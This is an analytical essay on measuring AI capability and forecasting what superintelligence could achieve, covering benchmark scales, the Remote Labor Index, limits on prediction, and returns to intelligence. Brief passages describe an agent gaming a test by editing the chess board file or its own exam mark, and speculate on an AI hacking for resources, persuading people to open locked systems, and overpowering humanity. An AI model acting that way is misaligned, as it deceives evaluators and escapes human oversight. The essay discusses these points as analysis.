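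Two explanations fit these results. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything, including tasks nobody has thought of. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Scores would rise together in both worlds, but in the contingent one a high score would be little help in predicting performance on a task that no developer had worked on. Epoch AI takes Claude's uneven profile as weak evidence for the contingent world. It suggests that a better test would be to see whether the general score predicts results on a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has trained on.

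### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

To make such a test possible, researchers need a general score that doesn't depend on every model having taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and fitted the formula

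score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

This is close to the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 4, a model half a unit above that level scores 88% and a model half a unit below it scores 12%. Models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models whose tests overlap with theirs. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues fixed them using an old benchmark, WinoGrande. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

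For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounted for about 81% of the variation in scores on average. It also matched METR's time horizons, which Ho and colleagues hadn't used to build the scale. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon using about 60% of the models METR had measured, and checked it on the rest. The fit had an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. The line gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, while METR measured 2 hours and 17 minutes.

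The trend also held up well. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, equivalent on their line to a 7.6-fold increase in time horizon. Applied to METR's figure for GPT-5, that growth would give a horizon of about 29 hours by November 2026. METR then reported 27 hours. The agreement is partly luck, because METR had switched to harder tasks. METR's own trend would also have given much the same forecast without the index. A forecast made in September 2024 would have been too low, because models that reason at length before answering arrived soon afterwards.

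Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model's capabilities. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. The scale also depends on which benchmarks people have built. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the scale without any change in the models.

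### Rating what each task demands

Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and co-authors dropped the single score in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote 18 rubrics for rating how much ability or knowledge a question requires in areas such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, natural science and understanding other minds. *Scales++* (2025) reuses most of these rubrics to choose smaller sets of test questions. It has a language model rate each question from 0 to 5 on each rubric.

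The ratings can be combined with a system's right and wrong answers to build a profile of its abilities. Suppose one model usually succeeds up to level 4 in logical reasoning but only up to level 2 in spatial reasoning, while a second usually succeeds up to level 3 in both. The first will probably fail a new question that demands level 3 in both, and the second has a reasonable chance, even though averaging their levels gives both models the same single score.

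This is a full predictive link, because it uses measurements to forecast how a system will do on a particular question it has never seen. Unlike a single score, it requires someone to rate the new task's demands correctly before anyone has tried it. That is fairly easy for an exam question, but nobody knows what level of reasoning a cure for ageing would require, or whether reasoning is the main obstacle.

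### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on paid freelance work and comes close to the unusual test that Epoch AI wanted. The researchers bought 240 completed projects, mostly from freelancers, in 23 categories of work, including architecture, animation, product design and audio production. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The average project took a person 29 hours and cost about $630. Three people compare each agent's work with the professional's, and the agent's work passes if a majority think a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that models can't train on them.

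In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, or six out of 240. Models with excellent results on other benchmarks did no better. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the index with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks in 44 occupations. GPT-5.2 equalled or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval tasks but passed 2.5% of the index's projects. Both benchmarks are meant to represent economically valuable work, but GDPval consists mostly of research and writing.

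Scores then rose quickly. The best agent reached 4.2% by February 2026, and by July Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the model of the same name. Better models account for only part of the increase. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software, while those tested in July had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticize their work.

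Nobody could have used a general index to forecast this rise in October 2025, because the formula needs a slope, which can't be estimated from six agents that all scored between 0.8% and 2.5%. At 0.55 units a year, capability should have grown by about 0.6 units over the next thirteen months. That growth would have raised the best score from 2.5% to 8% if the slope were 2, or to 48% if it were 6.

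Forecasting became easier once the scores were no longer near the bottom of the scale. The formula implies that when capability grows steadily, the log-odds of the score *s*, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), rise in a straight line. Extending the line through the October and February results gives 13% for November, and extending the line through February and July gives 38%. The later forecast was only 3 percentage points too low, but it used earlier results on the same benchmark rather than a general index.

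The gaps between models provide a harder test of the single number. If one capability governed every benchmark, a model that lay halfway between two others on one benchmark, in log-odds, would lie halfway between them on all the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 scores between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 on the benchmarks below, so each of them implies a score for it on the Remote Labor Index:

| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Implied index score for Opus 5.5 |
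|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 32.4% | 45.5% | 49.1% | 36% |
| OSWorld 2.1 (computer use) | 83.5% | 87.2% | 89.3% | 30% |
| AutomationBench (business) | 31.4% | 42.5% | 51.4% | 30% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 56.3% | 62.3% | 69.9% | 26% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research) | 52.6% | 58.7% | 74.6% | 23% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (knowledge) | 65.6% | 67.7% | 74.2% | 22% |

Its real score was 21.3%. The six forecasts average 28%, which is a reasonable estimate, and with only 240 projects some of the error may be chance. But none of the forecasts was too low, and the one from the coding benchmark at the top of the table was 15 points too high. The same calculation does worse for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It predicts a score of 31% from FrontierCode and 7% from Humanity's Last Exam, but the real score was 20.8%.

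Even these forecasts used the index scores of two closely related models. Without those scores, the benchmarks would have given little indication that Fable 5.2 would score almost twice as high as Opus 5.5, because its lead on most of them is modest.

The length of a project is no better a guide to whether agents can complete it. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates on the index didn't fall as projects got longer, so METR's method of measuring time horizons doesn't work there. Agents still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

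### Beyond the range of the data

Most of the successful forecasts are interpolations. They estimate how a system will do on tasks like those already tested, at a level of ability that other systems have nearly reached. Forecasting what a superintelligence could do requires extrapolating to both harder tasks and greater ability.

The Center for AI Safety made a much smaller extrapolation, from older models to newer ones, when it tried to replace its human judges with an AI. It adjusted the AI until the judge passed about 3% of four older models' work, as people had. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A score may thus keep ranking systems correctly outside the range in which it was calibrated, even when its predictions of what they can do are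 wrong by a factor of two or three.

If nobody has completed a task, there are no successes from which to estimate its difficulty. Suppose the best systems have a capability of 3 on Ho and colleagues' scale, and all of a hundred attempts at some task have failed. If the slope is 4, a difficulty of 5 would explain the failures, since each attempt would have about one chance in 3,000 of succeeding. A difficulty of 10 would explain them about as well. A superintelligence with a capability of 6 would succeed 98% of the time if the difficulty were 5, but only about once in nine million attempts if it were 10. Measuring the system's capability more precisely wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is about the task's difficulty.

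Mathematics is a partial exception, because AI systems have begun to solve problems that people had failed to solve, and a computer can check the proofs. Genewein and colleagues cite one such proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. With a record of enough successes and failures, researchers could estimate how hard unsolved problems tend to be and test forecasts of how AI systems will do on the next batch. Such a record would build up far more slowly in medicine, where a proposed treatment for ageing might take decades to check.

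## What greater intelligence can achieve in the physical and social world

What an AI system can achieve depends on its intelligence and on computation, experiments, time, materials and people's cooperation. Two copies of the same AI would get the same score on any test of reasoning, even if one ran on a laptop with no internet connection and the other worked for a company that gave it a laboratory, a budget and a thousand employees. But only the second copy could develop a drug. The dispute is about how far greater intelligence can make up for a shortage of such resources.

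### Limits that apply to any system

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limits that even a superintelligence would face:

- Physics: no signal travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.
- Real time: experiments on things that nobody can simulate accurately, such as organisms and economies, run at the world's own speed.
- Manipulation of matter: some arrangements of atoms are impossible to build with finite space and energy, and building the others takes time and materials.
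- Observability: measurements are incomplete and imprecise, which limits both prediction and control.
- Complexity: some computing problems take an impractical number of steps.
- Logic: no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop.

Some of these limits are too remote to matter much. The minimum energy for erasing a bit is so small that a one-gigawatt data centre at room temperature could erase about 3 × 10^29 bits a second before it reached the limit, far more than today's chips could erase with the same power. The logical limit rarely gets in the way either, because programmers often prove that a particular program stops, even though no method works for every program.

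Genewein and colleagues admit that the list doesn't make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. A limit rules out a feat only if somebody can show that the feat would exceed it. This is easy for a trip to the nearest star within a year, since even light takes more than four years, but nobody has a similar calculation for ageing. Some turtles live for 200 years, so physics allows an animal to last that long, but we can't infer from this whether anyone could make a human body do the same.

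### How far ahead anyone can predict

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and that the starting measurements are accurate to one part in a thousand. Ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand, so the forecast becomes useless after 20 days. If the instruments were a thousand times more accurate, they would buy only ten more doublings, and the forecast would last 40 days. In general,

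range = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error).

Forecasting the weather a year ahead would require measurements accurate to about one part in 10^55. A more intelligent forecaster could build a better model and make better use of the data, but it couldn't change how quickly errors double, which is a property of the atmosphere.

Prediction can also fail because the available information is only weakly related to the outcome. Suppose someone tosses 100 fair coins and then a special coin, whose chance of landing heads equals the share of heads among the hundred. An expert who counts the heads will call the special coin correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who just guesses. A more intelligent predictor with the same information could not do better than the expert.

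The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that limits on prediction restrict how useful intelligence can be. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts that these limits are real but replies that their existence doesn't show that people are near them.

A system can also control things that it can't predict far ahead. A pilot can correct for each gust as it comes without predicting every gust in the next hour. As in Touchette and Lloyd's chaotic example, a controller needs only enough new information at each step to keep up with the growth of errors. Chaos even helps a controller with good measurements, because the effects of small pushes grow too. In the 1980s NASA engineers used the chaotic motion of a spacecraft near the Earth and the Moon to send it to a comet with very little fuel.

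### Hard problems and good-enough answers

Most results on computational hardness concern exact answers in the worst case, and an approximate answer is often good enough, so hardness may restrain AI less than Adams hoped.

For the salesperson with 60 cities to visit, for example, a computer can quickly find the shortest network of straight roads that connects all the cities. Removing one leg from the best round trip leaves a route that also connects them all, so the shortest network can't be longer than the best trip. Driving along every road in the network and back therefore visits every city and covers at most twice the best distance. More sophisticated methods usually get within a few per cent of the best distance.

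Approximation doesn't help when a nearly correct answer is useless. An encryption key with one wrong digit won't decrypt the message, and cryptographers look for problems that are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst ones. Computational complexity therefore limits codebreaking much more than it limits planning delivery routes.

In October 2026, AI systems overturned one of the best-known assumptions about computational hardness. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether *n* yes-or-no variables can be set to meet a list of conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every setting takes 2^*n* steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that every method needs at least 2^(ε*n*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed ε above zero. Under ETH, a better method might halve the exponent, but successive improvements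 could not bring it arbitrarily close to zero as a share of *n*.

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) explains that the running times of the algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic have an exponent of order *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which shrinks relative to *n* as *n* grows. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* adds that OpenAI's proof passed a check in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. The checked version gives a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

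But the exponent's share of *n* shrinks extremely slowly. If we ignore constant factors, it is about 97% for a million variables and 66% for 2^100 variables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large a problem must be before the new method beats the best older ones. Even after improvements to the algorithm, the estimate for general 3-SAT is about 2^8,600,000,000 variables, while the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. The paper also proves that no algorithm of the same general design can beat the older ones below about 2^6000 variables.

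Hundreds of other hardness results assumed ETH. Brunner and colleagues show that many of them hold almost unchanged under an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. For finding a salesperson's shortest tour of *n* points on a flat map, ETH ruled out any running time whose exponent grows more slowly than √*n*. The older hypothesis still rules out an exponent of *n*^0.49. For a million points, that lowers the bound on the exponent from 1,000 to about 870. Some approximation also stays hard. If the older hypothesis is true, no fast method can reliably tell lists of conditions that can all be met from lists where a certain share must fail.

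According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo expects almost no one outside the field to be affected immediately. A forecaster who had relied on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) to predict the limits of AI would have been wrong in theory but right about every 3-SAT problem anyone will ever write down.

### The dispute over returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the useful question is how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. Just as an air force short of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, a research project short of data may gain little from more intelligence.

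He lists five things that can limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, unpredictability, constraints from people (such as laws and habits) and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. A superintelligence might do little better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* gives the American healthcare system as an example of a human constraint. People have had creative ideas for reforming it for decades, but they lack the political will.

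Amodei applies this to "powerful AI", which he defines as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, runs as millions of copies, and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He repeats this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He guesses that such an AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical that it could achieve 100 years of progress in one.

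A simple calculation shows why much faster thinking might speed up research only about tenfold. Suppose a project takes ten years, nine of them spent on thinking and one on waiting for cells to grow and animals to age. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast finishes the thinking in 33 days, so the project takes about 1.1 years. Infinitely fast thinking would save only another 33 days. If the waiting took five of the ten years, faster thinking alone would always less than double the pace. But a system that needed half as many experiments would also halve the waiting. Much of the dispute is about how many experiments better thinking can replace.

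Amodei thinks biology has high returns to intelligence because so much depends on a few discoveries. He estimates that major discoveries, usually new tools or techniques, come about once a year and together drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

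*Machines of Loving Grace* also predicts that human lifespan could double to about 150 years. Amodei guesses that the most important requirement is a reliable measurement of how fast a person is ageing. Researchers could then tell within months whether a treatment was working, instead of waiting decades to see who lived longer. Many clinical trials are slow because the drug barely works and only a large study can detect the benefit, so he expects effective drugs to get through trials faster. For example, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

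### Large returns as a definition

The LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* objects that these predictions are too modest. It defines believing in superintelligence as believing that greater intelligence would keep yielding large returns in new ways to steer the world, even well past the human level, and that building such a system is practical. On this definition, Amodei's millions of geniuses don't count. A commenter replied that most people, including Bostrom, use "superintelligence" to mean something much smarter than us, and that its impact is a separate question.

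The commenter is right about measurement, because writing large returns into the definition would make it useless for forecasting, just as defining intelligence as power does. Whether greater intelligence actually brings large returns is still worth testing. Another commenter split the disagreement into parts that need different evidence: how intelligent a machine can become, how hard the world is to change, and whether the machine would choose to hold back.

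In an interview that the commenters quote, Amodei doubts that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses, though he grants that some activities, such as chess, have a very high ceiling. He adds that an AI with no need to care about people might go to Mars and build its own automated society, whereas one that works with people can change things only as fast as people can humanely accept. His forecast is therefore partly about how a well-behaved system would act, which makes it less informative about what an indifferent one could do.

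The case for large returns to greater intelligence starts from differences between people. Every human brain weighs about three pounds and runs on about 20 watts, yet some people make discoveries that their colleagues couldn't. A machine doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on so little power, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the useful range of intelligence ended just above the best human. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, one reader complains that he gives no reason for AI to stop near that level. Amodei expects AI to build smarter AI, but he thinks the other limiting factors will reduce the effect.

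Supporters of large returns also question the need for so many experiments. One commenter argued that because our best theory of physics fits on a postcard, experiments in principle mostly save computation. Others replied that you can't work out what a dog is from the laws of physics alone, because biology depends on historical accidents that somebody has to observe. The view that withstood these objections is that a superintelligence would need some new data, but far less than people do.

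CRISPR is good evidence for this position, because the crucial facts were in print for decades before anyone saw their use. But it doesn't show how many more discoveries could be made from existing data. The differences between people likewise show that better thinking is possible, but not how much it could achieve in the physical world. The two sides disagree mainly about speed, since Amodei expects intelligence to overcome most of the obstacles eventually, for instance by replacing slow animal experiments with faster laboratory methods.

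### Intelligence, bodies and power

A person who loses both legs can achieve fewer goals but hasn't become less intelligent. This suggests using a separate word, such as "competence", for what a system can achieve in a particular situation. Competence depends on intelligence, but also on senses, limbs, tools, computing hardware and existing knowledge. A company can do more than any one of its employees partly because it has more workers and money, so its achievements are weak evidence of its intelligence.

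The Legg-Hutter formula separates an agent's intelligence from its body by counting the body as part of the environment. A forecast of what a system can achieve must therefore also specify what the system can observe and move. Testers can measure the effect of each factor by changing it while holding the others fixed. The rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index does not isolate the effect of intelligence, because the agents got more time and better software along with better models.

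Patel similarly separates intelligence from political power. Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy, which reward strategic reasoning, give a misleading picture of power in the real world. Donald Trump is powerful because he gets his authority from a government that hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate. Inventors often have very little power. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave, though Britain built an empire partly because it had so many people like him. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink the world.

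A reply to Patel's essay argues that human geniuses need other people's trust because they can't do everything themselves. A brilliant physicist, for example, may be hopeless at politics. The reply argues that a single AI could combine both talents and run as thousands of nearly identical copies that cooperate towards the same goals.

The reply is convincing about cooperation among the copies, assuming they share goals. The copies would still need factories, electricity and permission, most of which people control today. An AI that could buy these things, or persuade people to provide them, might not need anyone to recognize its authority. Patel's commercial route could then lead to the concentration of power feared in the reply.

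### Mathematics and laboratory science

Mathematics shows what AI can do when answers are easy to check. In summer 2026 OpenAI gave an early version of its Astra model ten problems whose main results had not advanced in at least a decade. It solved all ten for less than $2,000 each, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. But the ten were not a fair sample. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success.

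OpenAI's October release gives a better idea of the success rate. Retraction Watch reported that the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. According to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. The Xena Project reported that about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check.

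More computation can sometimes solve a harder problem. The Next Web reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours to prove that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, which is equivalent to one agent working non-stop for about 100 years. The work didn't require building a laboratory or waiting for anything to grow. Scientific American reports that the proof passed a check in Lean.

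In laboratory science, AI has sped up thinking much more than testing. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before they had published the result, Penadés described the problem to Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* recounts that within two days the system returned five ranked hypotheses, with the team's answer at the top. The team still needed experiments to know that the answer was right, and we can't tell from one success how often Co-Scientist's top hypothesis is correct.

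Testing hypotheses has become a bottleneck. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 54% saw AI adding value in regulatory submissions and reports, but only 1% at the laboratory bench.

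When a laboratory has a long backlog of hypotheses, greater intelligence can still help by choosing which to test. Annalisa Pawlosky of Google's Co-Scientist team says the difficulty is shifting from running experiments to choosing them (Buntz, 2025, *Google on how AI will extend researchers*). Suppose a laboratory can test 50 hypotheses a year, and one in every hundred is true. If it chooses at random, it will confirm one every two years on average. If an AI can pick out a group in which one in five is true, the laboratory will confirm ten a year, a twentyfold gain with no extra experiments. According to *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026), AI should also improve the design of each new experiment by comparing earlier results with the competing hypotheses.

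*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will accelerate at different rates, depending on how well they remove obstacles to checking results. In some laboratories, software can already order and run experiments much as it would run computer programs. In medicine, AI could shorten clinical trials by finding suitable patients in health records, but researchers would still have to wait for the patients' outcomes.

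### Persuasion and forecasting

Experiments have found AI at least as persuasive as ordinary people in short conversations. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where their persuasiveness differed.

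Training a language model to persuade seems to increase its persuasiveness more than greater general ability does. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. Both had more effect than using a larger model. The most persuasive models packed their arguments with information and also made more false claims.

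These experiments measured how much a single conversation changed people's opinions, mostly on political issues. They didn't test whether an AI could persuade an engineer to open a locked system, or an official to ignore a warning, while colleagues advised against it, as a takeover might require. Participants were also paid to take part and listen, whereas an AI in the world would first have to get people's attention and, for larger requests, their trust.

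Forecasting contests test how much better thinking improves predictions made from the same public information. In earlier research, Philip Tetlock, who studies political judgement, found that experts predicted long-term events no better than untrained newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein attributed this to the difficulty of the task. For example, the twentieth century would have gone very differently if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and nobody could have predicted that.

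Skill can make much more difference to shorter-range forecasts. Tetlock's later contests used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the square of the forecast's error, so lower is better. If you say there is an 80% chance of rain and it rains, you score 2 × 0.2², or 0.08. Always saying 50% scores 0.5. In the first year, the best participants, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters scored 0.07. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead, though most of them had no special knowledge of the subjects.

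Superforecasters thus showed that most people were well short of the limits of prediction. By late 2025, language models were approaching the superforecasters. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute gave superforecasters about 0.16 and the best model about 0.20 on the same scale, though it used a different set of questions. Extending the trend line, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026. Nobody knows how low a score is possible, because some of the remaining error comes from events no one could foresee. Good forecasting also doesn't guarantee influence, since an AI that correctly gives a war a 90% chance may be unable to stop it.

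### What each claimed ability seems to need most

The evidence suggests a different bottleneck for each ability that people attribute to superintelligence. The following assignments are judgements, not measurements:

| Claimed ability | Where intelligence helps | Input that appears to bind |
|---|---|---|
| Improving itself | Ideas for better algorithms | Computation for experiments and training |
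| Long-range strategy | Comparing plans and correcting errors | Predictability of events |
| Social manipulation | Finding arguments and facts | People's attention and trust |
| Hacking | Finding and testing flaws | Access to targets before defenders repair them |
| Nanotechnology and other inventions | Designs and choice of experiments | Experiments and tools for making things |
| Economic productivity | Office work and organization | Materials, machinery and legal permission |
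| Curing ageing | Choosing which treatments to test | Time, and a reliable measure of ageing |
| Overpowering humanity | Coordinating many copies | Control of energy, factories and weapons |
| Settling other galaxies | Designing the spacecraft | Energy and travel time |

In hacking, as in mathematics, an AI can test its own work quickly, since a break-in either succeeds or fails. Genewein and colleagues cite a case where OpenAI's AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, each of which could give an ordinary user more control over the computer. Research on ageing is close to the opposite extreme, where testing is very slow. Self-improvement lies in between, because an AI can write a better training program in minutes but may have to wait weeks to see how the new model turns out.

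Computation is also getting cheaper much faster than the other inputs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a computation that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, while a drug trial that takes five years today would take just as long.

A system may be able to use one input to get another. An AI with too little computing power could earn money and rent more, and one without a laboratory could pay people to run its experiments. It could also get either by hacking. Human cooperation can supply nearly everything else in the table's last column except time and predictability, so a modest gain in persuasion or income might matter more than a large gain in scientific reasoning. How much more depends on what people are willing to sell and whether they notice that the buyer is an AI.

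## What a usable definition would have to show

Yudkowsky set out what he wanted from a definition of intelligence in 2008, during his argument with Hanson about production functions. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* lists eight criteria:

- Function: the definition should describe what intelligence does. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, doesn't help with this. A machine that nobody can tell from a bird must be able to fly, but knowing that won't help you build an aeroplane.
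- Quantity: aircraft designers need to calculate lift, so a label such as "flies" or "doesn't fly" is too crude.
- No human yardstick: using IQ for machines would be like designing the Wright brothers' aeroplane around a "Fly-Q" test standardized on pigeons.
- Different goals: one should be able to compare minds that want different things.
- Observation: an observer should be able to infer a system's goals from its behaviour, without assuming them at the start.
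- Shortcuts: the definition should give credit for solutions outside the expected rules. In real life, nothing stops a chess player from plucking the opponent's queen off the board.
- Measurability: there should be a practical test.
- Fit with abilities: anything that could build nanotechnology and a Dyson sphere should score very high, and anything that couldn't build a wooden wagon, even if it wanted to and had hands, should not.

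Yudkowsky admitted that measurability conflicts strongly with the criteria about shortcuts and different goals, and that his own definition essentially gives up measurability. They conflict because an examiner has to fix the rules and the goal in advance. For example, an AI agent asked to win a game of chess might do so by editing the file that records where the pieces are. Disqualifying the agent would punish a creative shortcut, but accepting the win would mean the exam no longer measures chess, and would leave the examiner with no obvious reason to object if the next agent edits its own exam mark.

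Comparing agents is no easier when each pursues its own goal. One agent might try to prove a theorem while another tries to keep a room at 20 degrees. If both succeed, the examiner can't compare them without knowing how hard each goal was. Measuring that difficulty requires a default distribution, which nobody can calculate for most real problems.

The criterion about abilities is too weak to ensure that a score predicts what a system can do, though it comes closer than the other criteria. It requires that anything able to build a Dyson sphere scores high, and that anything with a very high score can build a wagon. A measure could meet both conditions even if most systems with top scores could build nothing much harder than a wagon. A forecaster needs to know how likely a system with a given score is to succeed at building the sphere.

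### Requirements that somebody can check

Among other things, a threshold for superintelligence needs a unit, just as a speed limit needs one to be enforceable. CeSIA's *Intelligence*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, gives the example of an object that "moved 5", which could mean metres, feet or royal cubits.

Anyone who defines superintelligence by a score has to specify what kind of scale the scores form. On an ordinal scale only the order matters, so replacing every score with its square root leaves the meaning unchanged. Chalmers's definition requires a machine to be at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. Suppose the mouse scores 1, the human 50 and the machine 100. The machine leads the human by 50 and the human leads the mouse by 49, so the machine just meets the definition. After we take square roots, the scores are 1, 7.1 and 10, and the machine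 falls well short because its lead is 2.9 and the human's is 6.1. "Far above" therefore needs at least an interval scale, on which differences between scores are meaningful. "Twice as intelligent" needs a ratio scale, which also has a true zero, as length does. The Celsius scale has no true zero, so 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C.

The verdict should also stay the same when someone changes a choice that has no right answer, such as the reference machine for the Legg-Hutter score. Better mathematics won't remove all these choices, since even the formula that met MacDermott and co-authors' six requirements didn't fix the unit. But anyone who proposes a measure could calculate it under twenty defensible sets of choices and publish all the results. If one system scores higher than another under nineteen of them, its lead is fairly secure, but if it scores higher under only eleven, the measure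 can't rank the pair.

A score also needs a stated environment and, as METR's spending curves show, a stated budget. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* asked whether a human mind with ten times the memory would work even slightly better, and suggested treating the ability to use extra resources as one dimension of intelligence.

For superintelligence, the hardest requirement may be a way to score work that the graders can't judge. Suppose experts assess an AI's business plans and are right about 85% of them, whether the plans are good or bad. A system whose plans were all good would score 85%. A system that had learned to write plans that experts always like would score 100%, even if every plan failed. Examiners can avoid this by using results that don't depend on the graders' skill. A computer can check a proof, anyone can check a forecast after the event, and a weak chess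 player can still see who won a game.

The measure also needs to predict what the system can do, with error bars. A prediction such as "This system will complete between 60% and 80% of these projects" is easy to refute once somebody has run the projects, unlike the claim "This system can do research."

### A validation study

Psychologists call a test reliable if it gives the same result when they repeat it, and valid if it measures what they want it to measure. Bathroom scales are reliable, but they aren't a valid test of fitness. To find out whether a measure of intelligence is a valid guide to what AI systems can do, researchers could take the following steps:

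1. Publish the measure before seeing any results, including the budget and every arbitrary choice.
2. Collect 100 tasks of many kinds whose outcomes are costly to obtain and hard to fake. For example, does a new catalyst work in a factory, does a negotiated contract make money, and does an authorized break-in reach a marked file? Keep the tasks secret from AI developers.
3. Choose about 20 systems, including some that came out in the same month but have different scores. Otherwise, the measure might do well just because newer systems are better at almost everything.
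4. Write down the probability of success that the measure implies for each system on each task. Do the same with simpler predictors, such as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that went into training the system), release date and the average of existing benchmarks.
5. Run the tasks and score all the forecasts with the logarithmic rule.
6. Repeat the analysis, using only the weaker systems to work out the link and the stronger ones to test it.

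Suppose training compute implies a 50% chance of success on each of 100 attempts. The new measure implies 80% for half of the attempts and 20% for the rest, and the actual success rates match. The new measure then beats training compute by about 28 bits, meaning its forecasts gave the actual results a probability over 200 million times as high.

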